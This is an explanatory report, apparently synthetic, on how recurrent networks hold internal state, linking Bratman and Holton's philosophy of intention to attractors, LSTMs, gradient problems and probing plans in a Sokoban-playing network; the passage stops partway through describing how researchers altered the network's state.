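# Recurrent neural networks and sustained internal state

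## Internal state, recurrence and what a will would require

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. A guessing game shows what carrying a state involves. One player secretly thinks of a number between 1 and 100. The other guesses, and the first may answer only "higher", "lower" or "you got it". If the secret is 42, a guess of 60 gets "lower" and a guess of 30 gets "higher". The answers are consistent because the first player remembers 42 from one guess to the next, although nobody says it aloud or writes it down.

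A player can also get through the same game without choosing a number. The player only has to remember which numbers the answers so far have left open, and make sure that each new answer leaves at least one. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes this strategy and what happens when a player doesn't keep track of the remaining range. In one game it reproduces, the Fast version of Google's Gemini 3 answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, although its first answer had already ruled out every number from 60 up.

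In a guessing game, a player who has chosen 42 and is keeping to that decision can look the same to the questioner as a player who has chosen no number and carefully tracks the range still possible. The second player is doing what researchers call state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date value of something that changes step by step. A will requires at least the ability to keep a decision, and whether a player has that ability cannot be judged from good answers alone.

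### The recurrence equation

Write s for the state, x for the input, and number the steps. Recurrence then means

s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)

The new state depends only on the previous state and the new input. For the range-keeper, s is the range of numbers still open, x is the latest guess, and f is the rule for narrowing the range. If this player answers "lower" whenever an open number lies below the guess, three steps run as follows.

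| Step | Range before (s_{t-1}) | Guess (x_t) | Answer | Range after (s_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | 60 | lower | 1–59 |
| 2 | 1–59 | 41 | lower | 1–40 |
| 3 | 1–40 | 70 | lower | 1–40 |

By the third step the player can forget the first two guesses, because the range 1–40 contains everything about them that still matters. The player who has picked 42 follows an even simpler rule, in which f copies the old state unchanged and the guess affects only the answer.

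In a neural network, f is arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually passes the total through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work side by side on the same input form a layer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Inference is the use of the trained network, with the weights fixed. During inference, therefore, only the activations change from step to step, and the ones the network carries forward are its state.

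A network with a single neuron shows the difference. Its state starts at zero and follows the rule s_t = w·s_{t-1} + x_t, with inputs 4, 0, 0. If the weight w is 1, the state goes 4, 4, 4. If w is 0.5, the state goes 4, 2, 1. In both cases w stays fixed across the three steps and only s changes, but only the first network retains the 4.

A recurrent network contains a loop, since its state goes back in at the next step. Drawing a fresh copy of the network for every step removes the loop from the picture. The name for this is unrolling the network in time, and the three-step game, with y for the answers, looks like this:

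```
          y_1              y_2              y_3
           ^                ^                ^
 s_0 --> [ f ] -- s_1 --> [ f ] -- s_2 --> [ f ] --> s_3
           ^                ^                ^
          x_1              x_2              x_3
```

The three boxes are one network with one set of weights. Mozer and colleagues unroll a network of three neurons in the same way, with a copy of all three for each step, and the result is an ordinary feedforward network, in which activation only moves forward. The drawing also shows that each box must be computed after the one before it, unless f has a form that lets several steps be combined into one. If w is 1, for instance, s_3 is the sum of the three inputs, which a computer can add in any order. Many other rules don't allow this, and training on long sequences is then slow.

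### The transformer in outline

Most large language models are transformers, which avoid that wait. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the earlier tokens according to those scores. During training, the network can process all the tokens of a text in parallel, because processing one token doesn't require the finished result from the one before.

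To reduce the computation needed to look back, the network stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token at every layer: a key, which attention uses for scoring, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. This store, called the context cache, grows with each token. After the final layer, the network produces probabilities for the next token. A program then picks a token and adds it to the input for the next run. A transformer that generates text therefore has a loop that runs through the text.

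A transformer differs from a recurrent network mainly in when it selects relevant information. Mozer and colleagues describe the transformer as keeping its whole history and often waiting to select what is relevant until it has to produce an answer, whereas a recurrent network filters information on arrival and compresses it into a state of limited size. Someone with a complete transcript of a conversation can often answer the same questions as someone with a good running summary, though the transcript is better for exact wording and the summary is better for knowing how things stand now.

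The context cache is a state in a broad sense, because it consists of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. But the network only adds to the cache and never rewrites an old entry, and information in it moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If a result first appears in layer 20 while the network processes one token, layer 5 cannot use it at the next token unless the network writes it out as a token and reads it in again. Mozer and colleagues consider this the transformer's basic weakness, because a state that needs updating at every step has to move to a higher layer each time, until no layers are left.

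### Intentions and desires

Keeping 42 in mind for the length of a game means holding a very small decision. Philosophers of action have studied in detail what holding a decision requires in general, and the most influential answer is Michael Bratman's planning theory. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) describes intentions as parts of larger, usually incomplete plans, whose role is to organise what a person does over time and together with others.

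One difference between intentions and desires is that intentions have to be consistent with each other. Someone can sensibly want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even knowing that there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, as Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), because no plan that included both could succeed.

Desires and intentions also differ in commitment. In their study of how people distinguish the two, Malle and Knobe (2001) give the example of Lisa, who wonders whether a man merely wishes to propose to her or has decided to. Learning that he strongly wishes to would not answer her question. On Bratman's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) explains it, even a desire stronger than all competing ones may not be an intention, because it need not commit the person to acting.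 An intention controls conduct, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and serves as a starting point for working out means. For a network, the corresponding difference is between activations that merely favour 42 over other numbers and a state in which 42 is settled and later computation relies on it.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding in advance. Deliberation takes time, and there is often little of it at the moment of action, so deciding early lets careful thought shape what happens later. People also need to coordinate, both with others and with themselves at other times. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That intention raises the problem of how to get to the airport, and his other plans narrow the possible solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to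 meet an old friend. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he can choose between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

None of this would work if the decision to take the flight were reconsidered every hour. Bratman therefore treats resistance to reconsideration as part of what an intention is. By default, a person does not reopen the question, though a plan can still change when circumstances do. Someone who comes to believe that the intended act is impossible has to reconsider, while someone who finds one more reason in its favour normally has no cause to. For the cases in between, Bratman gives the example of a person who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and discovers at the door that the tickets cost more than expected, though she has enough money with her. She might have chosen the concert had she known the price. But rethinking takes time and may disturb other plans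 built around the first one, so if the gain is small she does better to go in, even though reconsidering would have changed her mind.

Nobody can work out each time whether a plan is worth reconsidering, since that would itself be reconsidering it. People instead rely on habits of noticing some things and ignoring others, and Bratman judges a refusal to reconsider by whether the habit behind it is beneficial in the long run. These habits vary in strength. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, quotes a passage in which Bratman describes one plan that a person would reconsider after a slight surprise and another that they would reconsider only after something like an earthquake. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the idea early in computer science. They designed the reasoning component of an artificial agent with limited resources, and used the agent's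 plans to limit how much further reasoning it must do.

Hinchman (2017) asks why a plan should still make it rational to act if the person would drop it on thinking it over now. The person's present view would seem to count for more than the view they held last week. Hinchman finds Bratman's answer inadequate and proposes that a person who follows through is carried along by a story that includes both the earlier decision and the present act. This dispute is about what makes holding firm rational. Experiments on a network can address the separate question of whether a system does hold firm.

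### Resolutions

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) concerns resolutions, which are intentions people form to stand firm against inclinations they expect to have later. Someone who resolves to stop smoking, for example, expects to want a cigarette tomorrow. As Ginet explains in a review of the book, Holton thinks a resolution consists of two intentions, one to do something and another not to give up the first when the expected temptation comes. For Holton, weakness of will is abandoning a resolution too readily in response to the desires it was meant to defeat.

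The most useful part of his account here comes from the earlier essay *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, where Holton distinguishes revising a resolution from reconsidering and rehearsing it. Revising a resolution changes it, while reconsidering suspends it while the question is open. Rehearsing means reminding oneself of the resolution, and perhaps of the reasons for it, without putting it in doubt. In practice, reconsidering under temptation quickly turns into revising. Holton compares this to drawing the bolts on a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water.

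Holton finds support in Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one biscuit at once or two if they waited. Children who could see the biscuits were much worse at waiting than children who could not, even when the biscuits in view were the two they would get for waiting. Those who lasted mostly kept their minds off the food by singing or covering their eyes, and occasionally they quietly repeated that they were waiting for two. He interprets the sight of the biscuits as provoking reconsideration, and the quiet repetition as rehearsal. Mischel's experiments did not measure reconsideration, so this is an interpretation, but it applies well to machines, because reading a stored decision and rewriting it are different operations. A system that risked rewriting a decision whenever it read it would be bad at keeping resolutions.

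A person can also hold to a resolution too firmly. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one. Carrying on would be stubborn. Holton defines strength of will as the reasonable maintenance of a resolution, and he does not consider people weaker for dropping one after they lose faith in its premise, provided that they are not just rationalizing the temptation to give in.

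### Four tests

These accounts supply four properties that a held decision should have, and each can be tested in a network. The selection is this report's own. Neither philosopher gives this list, and Holton's lecture notes *Bratman on Intention* (2009) give a different one: control, stability, consistency, and coherence between means and ends. Consistency and coherence are left out below because they concern how several intentions and beliefs fit together, and it makes little sense to look for that before establishing that a network can hold a single decision. Persistence and revision are listed separately because people already have memory and the capacity for further thought, whereas in a network both depend on the design.

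*Persistence* means that the decision is still there at a later step without anyone having restated it from outside. Bratman speaks of an intention surviving until the time of action, and Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, notes that a standing intention can lie dormant. Persistence is not shown if a user reminds the model of the decision or a program reinserts the goal at every turn. It is harder to judge when a model writes the decision into its own text and reads it back, because the words come from the model but return to it as input. People who put milk on a shopping list still intend to buy it, which is a reason to count this case as persistence. However, the strict reading, which requires the decision to survive in the activations themselves, is the one that distinguishes between designs, so anyone judging persistence has to say where the decision was kept.

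A network has *revision* if further processing can change its decision when no new input arrives, for example during extra steps on blank input. This property is harder to find in Bratman and Holton, who are more concerned with why people hold firm against new information, like the ticket price, or temptation, like the smoker's, than with how further thought alone changes a decision. The clearest philosophical case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the usual version, a rich eccentric offers a fortune to anyone who on Monday forms the intention to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin on Wednesday, and pays on Tuesday for the intention alone. By Wednesday the money is in the bank and nothing unforeseen has happened. Bratman thinks it would then be irrational not to reconsider and change one's mind. Holton agrees that anyone who did reconsider ought to drop the plan, and is unsure only about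 whether to reconsider. Both therefore accept that thinking again can properly overturn a decision without new information. The test is for the ability to revise, not how often a network uses it, because a network that abandoned its decisions whenever it had time to think would fail the next test.

*Stability* requires that a decision survive distraction but remain open to revision for a good reason. A network that loses its secret number after a few irrelevant sentences fails the first requirement, and one that keeps a plan after learning that the plan is impossible fails the second. Makowski adds a distinction that matters more for machines than it may for people. Inertia in physics is passive, since a thing stays as it is because nothing has pushed it. Stability can also come from an active process that restores a system after a disturbance. A number that stays in memory because nothing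 has overwritten it may look the same as one that the network would restore, until something disturbs it, so a test of stability has to include a disturbance.

The last property is *control*, meaning that the decision causes the later action. Bratman's traveller plans to take a cab at six, sees that it is six, and normally at least tries to take one. But a system can store a decision without acting on it. In a second game that Mozer and colleagues reproduce, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in writing chose 42 as its secret number. When the user guessed 42, the model answered "lower", even though the number was still in its input. Reading a decision off the activations shows only that the information is there, so to establish control, an experimenter has to change the stored decision inside the network and see whether the action changes to match.

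The one-neuron network from earlier helps show how these tests can give different results. Suppose that after the 4 it receives a stray input of 0.1 at every step. With w at 1, it would hold its number perfectly without input, but the stray inputs add up, and after a hundred of them the state is 14. With w at 0.5, the state drifts towards 0.2 whatever number it began with, so the network fails on persistence. It also fails on revision. Its state does change when no input arrives, but every decision fades at the same rate and nothing resembling further thought produces the change. The equation doesn't settle whether the network passes the control test, which depends on whether some later output uses s. A preference that training has fixed in the weights lasts and may well govern behaviour, but it fails on revision because processing during use can't change it.

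On these accounts the tests are necessary conditions, but they describe how a decision normally behaves, so a single lapse does not show that there was never a decision. A smoker who has resolved to stop may still have one cigarette. The tests are not sufficient conditions, because even the causal link between intention and action requires more than the control test can establish. In a standard example from the philosophy of action, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, but the intention makes him nervous and he shakes from nerves. His intention caused the shaking, yet he did not shake intentionally. Passing all four tests would also leave open the questions of free will and consciousness.

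Not all philosophers accept the account of intention behind the tests. Some hold that an intention is just a desire joined to a belief. Sinhababu (2013) defends this view in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, but he accepts that it has to explain Bratman's central facts about intention, including its control of conduct, so the tests still largely apply. Philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe pose a more serious challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, and that no separate mental state lies behind the action. If they are right, a search through a network's activations could find things that an intention depends on, but not the intention itself.

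## How a classical recurrent network holds information

A recurrent neural network learns from examples how to update its state, whereas in the guessing game someone has to write the rule for narrowing the range before play starts. The examples also determine which parts of the past the network's state holds.

### The Elman network

The standard simple design is the Elman network. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, took an ordinary feedforward network, with a hidden layer between its inputs and outputs, and added a group of context units. After each step the context units receive an exact copy of the hidden layer's activations. At the next step they feed that copy into the hidden layer together with the new input. In today's notation,

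h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)

Here h is the state, W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. (Elman's units ranged from 0 to 1.) The recurrence is nonlinear because the previous state passes through this curve, so a computer normally has to work through the steps in order.

One of Elman's experiments shows what such a state can learn to hold. He put the consonants b, d and g in random order, then replaced every b with "ba", every d with "dii" and every g with "guuu". A network with 20 hidden units received the sequence one letter at a time and had to predict the next letter. After 200 passes through the training sequence, its errors on a new sequence were low for vowels and high for consonants, because the consonants came in random order. It could still predict when a consonant was due.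 In "guuu", another u follows the first and second u, but a consonant follows the third, so the current letter alone doesn't determine what comes next. The state had to carry a small count, which the network learned to keep through training on the prediction task, without explicit instruction to count.

*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) still defines a recurrent network by essentially the same equation, with several layers that each keep their own state. It also proves that, without the tanh, a network with L layers of n neurons can repeat each of its inputs after a delay of at most L(n−1) steps, so one layer of 20 neurons can manage a delay of up to 19 steps. The network must hold many inputs at once to do this, whereas holding a single yes or no takes only one neuron.

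### A memory made of one neuron

Take a neuron whose state feeds back into it with a weight of 2, and let b_t now stand for the input at step t:

h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + b_t)

Without input, any positive state moves towards 0.96 and stays there, because tanh(2 × 0.96) is again 0.96. Any negative state moves to −0.96 in the same way. A state of exactly zero also stays the same, but any small disturbance moves it away from zero. The neuron therefore stores one bit in the sign of its state. Its two resting states are attractors, which are states a network returns to after a small disturbance. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction, and the two basins here meet at zero.

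To flip the bit from negative to positive, an input must push the state above zero. At the negative resting state, the feedback contributes 2 × (−0.9575), or about −1.92, so a single pulse must exceed about 1.92. A pulse of 2.0 brings the state to 0.08, and with no further input it climbs through 0.17, 0.32, 0.57 and 0.81 toward 0.96. A pulse of 1.8 brings it only to −0.11, and it returns to −0.96.

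A much weaker input can switch the state from negative to positive if it lasts, because the input at each step arrives before the neuron has recovered from the previous one. With a constant input of 0.5, the state rises only to −0.80, then returns to −0.96 once the input ends. With 0.6, it becomes positive at the twelfth step. The threshold is the input at which the negative resting state disappears. This happens when the slope of the update, 2(1 − h²), equals 1 at the resting state, which gives h = −0.707 and an input of 0.53.

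The neuron that simply adds up its inputs drifted from 4 to 14 under a stray input of 0.1 at every step. The same input moves the tanh neuron only from −0.96 to −0.95, where it stays.

The memory lasts only if the feedback weight is larger than 1. With a weight of 0.5, zero is the only resting state, and a state of 0.96 falls below 0.001 within ten steps.

### Why a robust memory is hard to learn

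Training uses a gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the network's error. Backpropagation through time computes this gradient for a recurrent network by unrolling it into one copy per time step, running it forwards, and then working backwards from the error through the copies. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the influence of an early state on a later one as a product with one factor for every step between them.

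For the single neuron, each factor is the slope 2(1 − h²), which at rest is 2 × (1 − 0.917) = 0.166. Over ten steps the learning signal is multiplied by 0.166^10, or about 1.6 × 10^-8. Because of this shrinkage, called the vanishing gradient, a wrong answer caused by something ten steps earlier produces almost no correction at that step.

The cause is the same property that protects the memory. A neuron that returns to rest after every small disturbance keeps no trace of small changes made ten steps ago, and training works by measuring the effects of small changes. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) proved a general version of this in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. They wanted a system that could store information for any length of time, resist noise and be trainable in reasonable time. They showed that if a network stores a bit robustly in an attractor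 where disturbances shrink in every direction, the influence of early states on later ones goes to zero as time passes. Such a network can meet the first two requirements, but gradient training becomes less efficient as the time span grows. Changing the feedback weight of the single neuron shows the trade-off.

| Feedback weight | Resting states | Single pulse needed to flip | Sustained input needed to flip | Slope at rest | Learning signal left after ten steps |
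|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 8 × 10^-3 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 1.92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 1.6 × 10^-8 |
| 3 | ±0.99 | 2.98 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 7 × 10^-16 |

Bengio and colleagues also tried to train this neuron. The first three inputs of a sequence indicated one of two classes, the rest were noise, and the neuron had to show the class at the end. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial weight small, and with much longer sequences it became extremely difficult. But simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and needs no gradient, performed well on all three of their test problems, though it took at least ten times as long. Starting with short sequences also helped.

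Near zero, by contrast, the neuron's slope is 2, so small differences double at each step. Two neurons that start at 0.001 and −0.001 are at 0.96 and −0.96 thirteen steps later. A tiny change in a weight can then have a large effect on the result, and the gradient explodes. Pascanu and colleagues point out that crossing a boundary between two basins is enough to cause this. Their remedy is to clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its length exceeds a set limit. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes another remedy, truncated backpropagation through time, which stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. As a result, training can't pick up connections that span more steps than that. Neither method restores a gradient signal that has vanished.

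### The LSTM

Unlike the tanh neuron, the adding neuron can pass a learning signal back through any number of steps without shrinking it, because its feedback weight is 1 and so its slope is 1. However, every stray input stays in the total. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber kept the adder and used gates to control access to it. They called the design *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), or LSTM, and trained it to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

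A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 by which the network multiplies something else. The version now in general use has three gates:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)    candidate
c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t            cell
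h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)                      output
```

The symbol σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and the star multiplies two lists entry by entry. The state now consists of two lists, c and h. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell remains. The candidate is new content, and the input gate sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate sets how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network.

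Suppose a cell must hold the value 0.8. At the first step the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is 0.8, so c becomes 0.8. After that the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so c stays at 0.8 whatever the input. While the output gate is 0, h is 0 and the stored value affects nothing else. When the output gate opens to 1, h becomes tanh(0.8), or 0.66, and later computation can use it. This resembles the dormant intention that Ferreira describes. All three gates depend on x and h and not directly on c, so a value stored behind a closed output gate cannot open that gate. The signal to open it has to come from the input or from other cells.

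Real gates don't reach exactly 0 or 1, and the small differences add up over long periods. A forget gate of 0.99 halves the cell's content every 69 steps and leaves a fraction of 0.99^1000, about 4 × 10^-5, after 1,000 steps. At 0.999 the cell keeps 37% over the same period, and at 0.9999 it keeps 90%. The learning signal passed back along the cell shrinks by the same factors, because the slope of c_t with respect to c_{t-1} is f_t, apart from indirect routes through the gates. Over ten steps, a forget gate of 0.99 therefore preserves 90% of the signal, compared with a fraction of 1.6 × 10^-8 for the tanh neuron.

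The 1997 design had no forget gate, so old content always carried over in full. *Learning to forget* (2000), by Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins, showed that on a continuous stream of input with no marked endings, the state can grow without limit until the network breaks down. The paper introduced the forget gate so that a cell could learn to reset itself at suitable moments.

An LSTM cell and the tanh neuron can hold a value equally well, but the tanh neuron pushes a disturbed state back, which is the difference Makowski considers important. The LSTM cell keeps its content mainly because its input gate blocks new input, and whatever does get in remains. With a forget gate of 1, an input gate of 0.01 and a stray candidate value of 1 at every step, the cell's value rises by 1 over a hundred steps. A whole LSTM network can also learn to restore its state, because its outputs feed back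 into its gates. The equations alone don't show whether a network has learned this, so researchers have to examine the trained network.

### Attractors in trained networks

Attractors come in several shapes. A point attractor is an isolated resting state, like the two in the tanh neuron, and is suited to storing a choice among a few options. A line attractor is a continuous row of resting states and is suited to storing an amount. For example, a state might consist of two numbers, u and v, where u adds up its inputs and v shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step. Every state with v at zero is a resting state. A disturbance to v disappears within a few steps, while a disturbance to u remains. A ring attractor is a line that closes on itself and is suited to storing a compass heading, where 359 degrees is next to 0. Lines and rings correct errors that move the state off them, but not errors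 that move it along them.

To find such states in a network with hundreds of neurons, a program picks a state, runs the network for one step without input and measures how far the state moves. It then adjusts the state, leaving the weights alone, until the movement is close to zero, and repeats the search from many starting points. The program then approximates the network's update near each resting state with a matrix, whose eigenvalues give the factors by which disturbances in different directions grow or shrink at each step. A disturbance fades if its factor is below 1 and persists if it is near 1.

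*Review 36*, a set of reading notes on a 2013 paper by David Sussillo and Omri Barak, describes how they used this method on a network that had to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could flip. Searches from 600 starting points found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Between them lay saddles, which attract the state from every direction except one and guide it from one memory to another when a bit flips. The fixed point at zero plays the same role in the one-neuron memory.

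Training usually produces approximate fixed points. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains that an exact fixed point would hold a state forever, but a network trains only on sequences of limited length.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the search to networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They trained four designs, including the plain recurrent network and the LSTM, on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp.

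The activity of individual neurons in this network looked unintelligible, but across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's state, far more than in an untrained network. When the researchers started the network from states like the ones in those reviews and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve. The curve's main direction matched the direction in which the output layer reads the state. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards the positive end, words like "horrible" pushed it towards the negative end, and neutral words hardly moved it.

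The eigenvalues showed how long a word's effect lasts. In the slowest direction, which runs along the curve, an effect takes about 1,000 words to shrink to 37% of its size. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so roughly 84% of the first word's effect remains at the end. In the next two directions, an effect shrinks to 37% in about 100 words, much as with a forget gate of 0.99, and only 17% remains at the end of the review. Effects in all other directions fade faster.

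Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the network mostly counts positive and negative words. A count ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network might handle "not bad". They suspected a further mechanism because the gated networks did a few percentage points better than a simple classifier that only counts words. Their accuracy figures show this advantage on Yelp, where the LSTM scored 95.05% and the word counter 93.37%, but on IMDB the word counter scored 88.53% and beat all four recurrent designs. The matrix approximation has an error of about 10% for a single step, but errors build up over a review, and a network run entirely on the approximation classifies much worse than the original. The line attractor appeared in nearly every combination of design and data, though the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

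*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) supplied part of the missing mechanism, using a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of words over the next four steps. The network was a GRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM. It again had a line attractor, but it also had directions along which activity faded quickly, and this activity carried the effect of the modifying words. Its state therefore held both a lasting tally and a temporary setting for how to count the next few words. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the resting states for N classes form a shape with N−1 dimensions, so two classes give a line and three give a triangle.

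### Attractor models of decision in the brain

The next word can always shift a tally of good and bad words, so the tally is not yet a decision. Neuroscientists have used attractors to model the step from evidence to choice. *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002) simulates an experiment in which a monkey watches moving dots, judges which way most of them are going and reports its judgement with an eye movement. The model has one group of neurons for each direction. The neurons in a group excite one another, and each group suppresses the other through shared inhibitory neurons.

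Wang gave the model one second of input followed by a two-second delay. The activity of both groups stayed similar at first, and then one group became more active and suppressed the other. The winning group settled at about 20 spikes per second and the losing group at about 3, and both stayed there through the delay. With no overall motion in the dots, the model chose each direction about equally often over 1,000 trials. This happened even when Wang removed all randomness from the dots, because background activity was enough to determine which group won. In a version that could respond at any time, decisions took about 200 milliseconds when the motion was strong and 800 when it was weak.

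In Wang's model, the winning group fired at the same rate during the delay whether the evidence had been strong or weak, so the model keeps only the outcome. The review-reading network keeps the amount of evidence, so a mildly positive state differs from a strongly positive one. In Bratman's terms, a position on a line attractor resembles the strength of a desire, and a point attractor resembles a question someone has settled.

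Researchers still dispute how well this describes real brains. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* reports recordings from motor areas that strongly support the attractor account. While a choice was open, activity moved within a thin region of possible states, and at commitment the activity of the same cells moved into a different region. But *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* cites rodent experiments in which inhibitory cells also favoured particular choices, contrary to what the original models had predicted. This counts against the shared inhibition in Wang's model more than against competition itself, because selective inhibitory cells could suppress the rival group directly.

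### Attractors and the four tests

A point attractor passes the test of persistence by itself, since the state stays where it is without input. An approximate line attractor passes only for a while, and drift over very long inputs is a further problem. The attractor also provides stability, at least as resistance to distraction. But the tanh neuron responds only to the size, direction and duration of an input, so an irrelevant pulse of 2.0 flips it even though a good reason that arrives as a single pulse of 1.0 does not. Bratman's planner has habits of noticing some things and ignoring others, and a network needs something similar in its input weights or gates to remain open to good reasons.

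The stability that lets an attractor hold a state also prevents it from revising that state. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* notes that once a decision network has reached an attractor, its average activity stays fixed until conditions change. After a pulse of 2.0, the tanh neuron keeps changing without input, rising from 0.08 to 0.96, but it is only settling, and its sign never changes however many blank steps follow. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* reports that attractor models can reproduce human changes of mind, but that would count as revision only if further processing caused the switch, rather than new evidence or random noise. To revise, a network needs some process that can move its state from one attractor to another without input, and recurrent networks that learn to plan are the natural place to look for one.

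Whether a stored state controls a network's behavior depends on what reads it. In the review-reading network, the line of resting states points in the direction that the output layer reads, so moving the state along that line would change the verdict. Wang's model stores a choice but leaves out the eye movement that would carry it out. An LSTM cell whose output gate stays at 0 can keep a number for a thousand steps without affecting anything the network does.

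## Plans found inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

A small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban can revise a decision held in its state without receiving new information. Researchers can now follow much of how a plan forms in that state, fails and is replaced by another.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player moves one square at a time around a grid of walls and floor, and pushes a box by stepping into it. The player must get every box onto a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. A box in a corridor can also block the player from reaching everything behind it. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may therefore make the level unsolvable on the first move.

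In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten board. They gave it no rules, sample solutions or search program. The network received a reward for each box it placed on a target and a larger one for finishing the level. It lost a point for taking a box off a target and received a small penalty for every step.

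The network is an LSTM whose state is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one entry per square. A layer updates each square with a convolution, which combines the old values at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, making nine layer updates. Each run is called a tick. Because a convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, a route across the board has to grow square by square.

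After training, the network solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a deep feedforward network and 74% for an LSTM without the board layout. Guez and colleagues also made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but didn't help the LSTM without the board layout. They concluded that the network plans, though they said they were judging only by its behaviour.

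Good play on easy levels is poor evidence that a network carries a plan from one move to the next. Guez and colleagues trained a smaller version of the network and wiped its state at every step, and it still solved around 95% of the easy levels. A level counted as medium only if this memoryless version failed it ten times.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish between a plan and a search, both of which can be called "planning". A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A system could have a plan without any search, for instance by following the first workable route it found.

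The researchers trained their own copy of the network, which has 1.29 million parameters, and looked for plans using probes, simple models that read information out of activations. The most useful probe used the activations at one square to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 86.4%. The probe predicted the direction correctly at least 90% of the time fifty steps before a box moved.

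Prediction alone can mislead, as an older and much larger system, OpenAI Five, illustrates. It used five LSTMs to play the team video game Dota 2, one for each character. In 2019 it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained decoders to read the team's coming objectives from the LSTM states, and found signs of them 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a game against the world champions, a decoder predicted an attack on a tower, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy character came to defend it.

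This looks like a plan dropped for a good reason, but Raiman and colleagues did not test whether altering the states would change play. The decoders could have made the same prediction from a state that recorded only a weakly defended tower and a team nearby. They were also small multi-layer networks, so they could have done some of the inference themselves.

In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues did alter the state. Their probe reads a direction by multiplying the activations h by a list of weights p and adding up the results, written p·h. To raise this reading to a chosen level α with the smallest possible change, they set

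h' = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

With p = (1, 2) and h = (3, 0.5), the reading is 4. To raise it to 9, the formula adds p once, which gives h' = (4, 2.5) and a reading of 4 + 5 = 9. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

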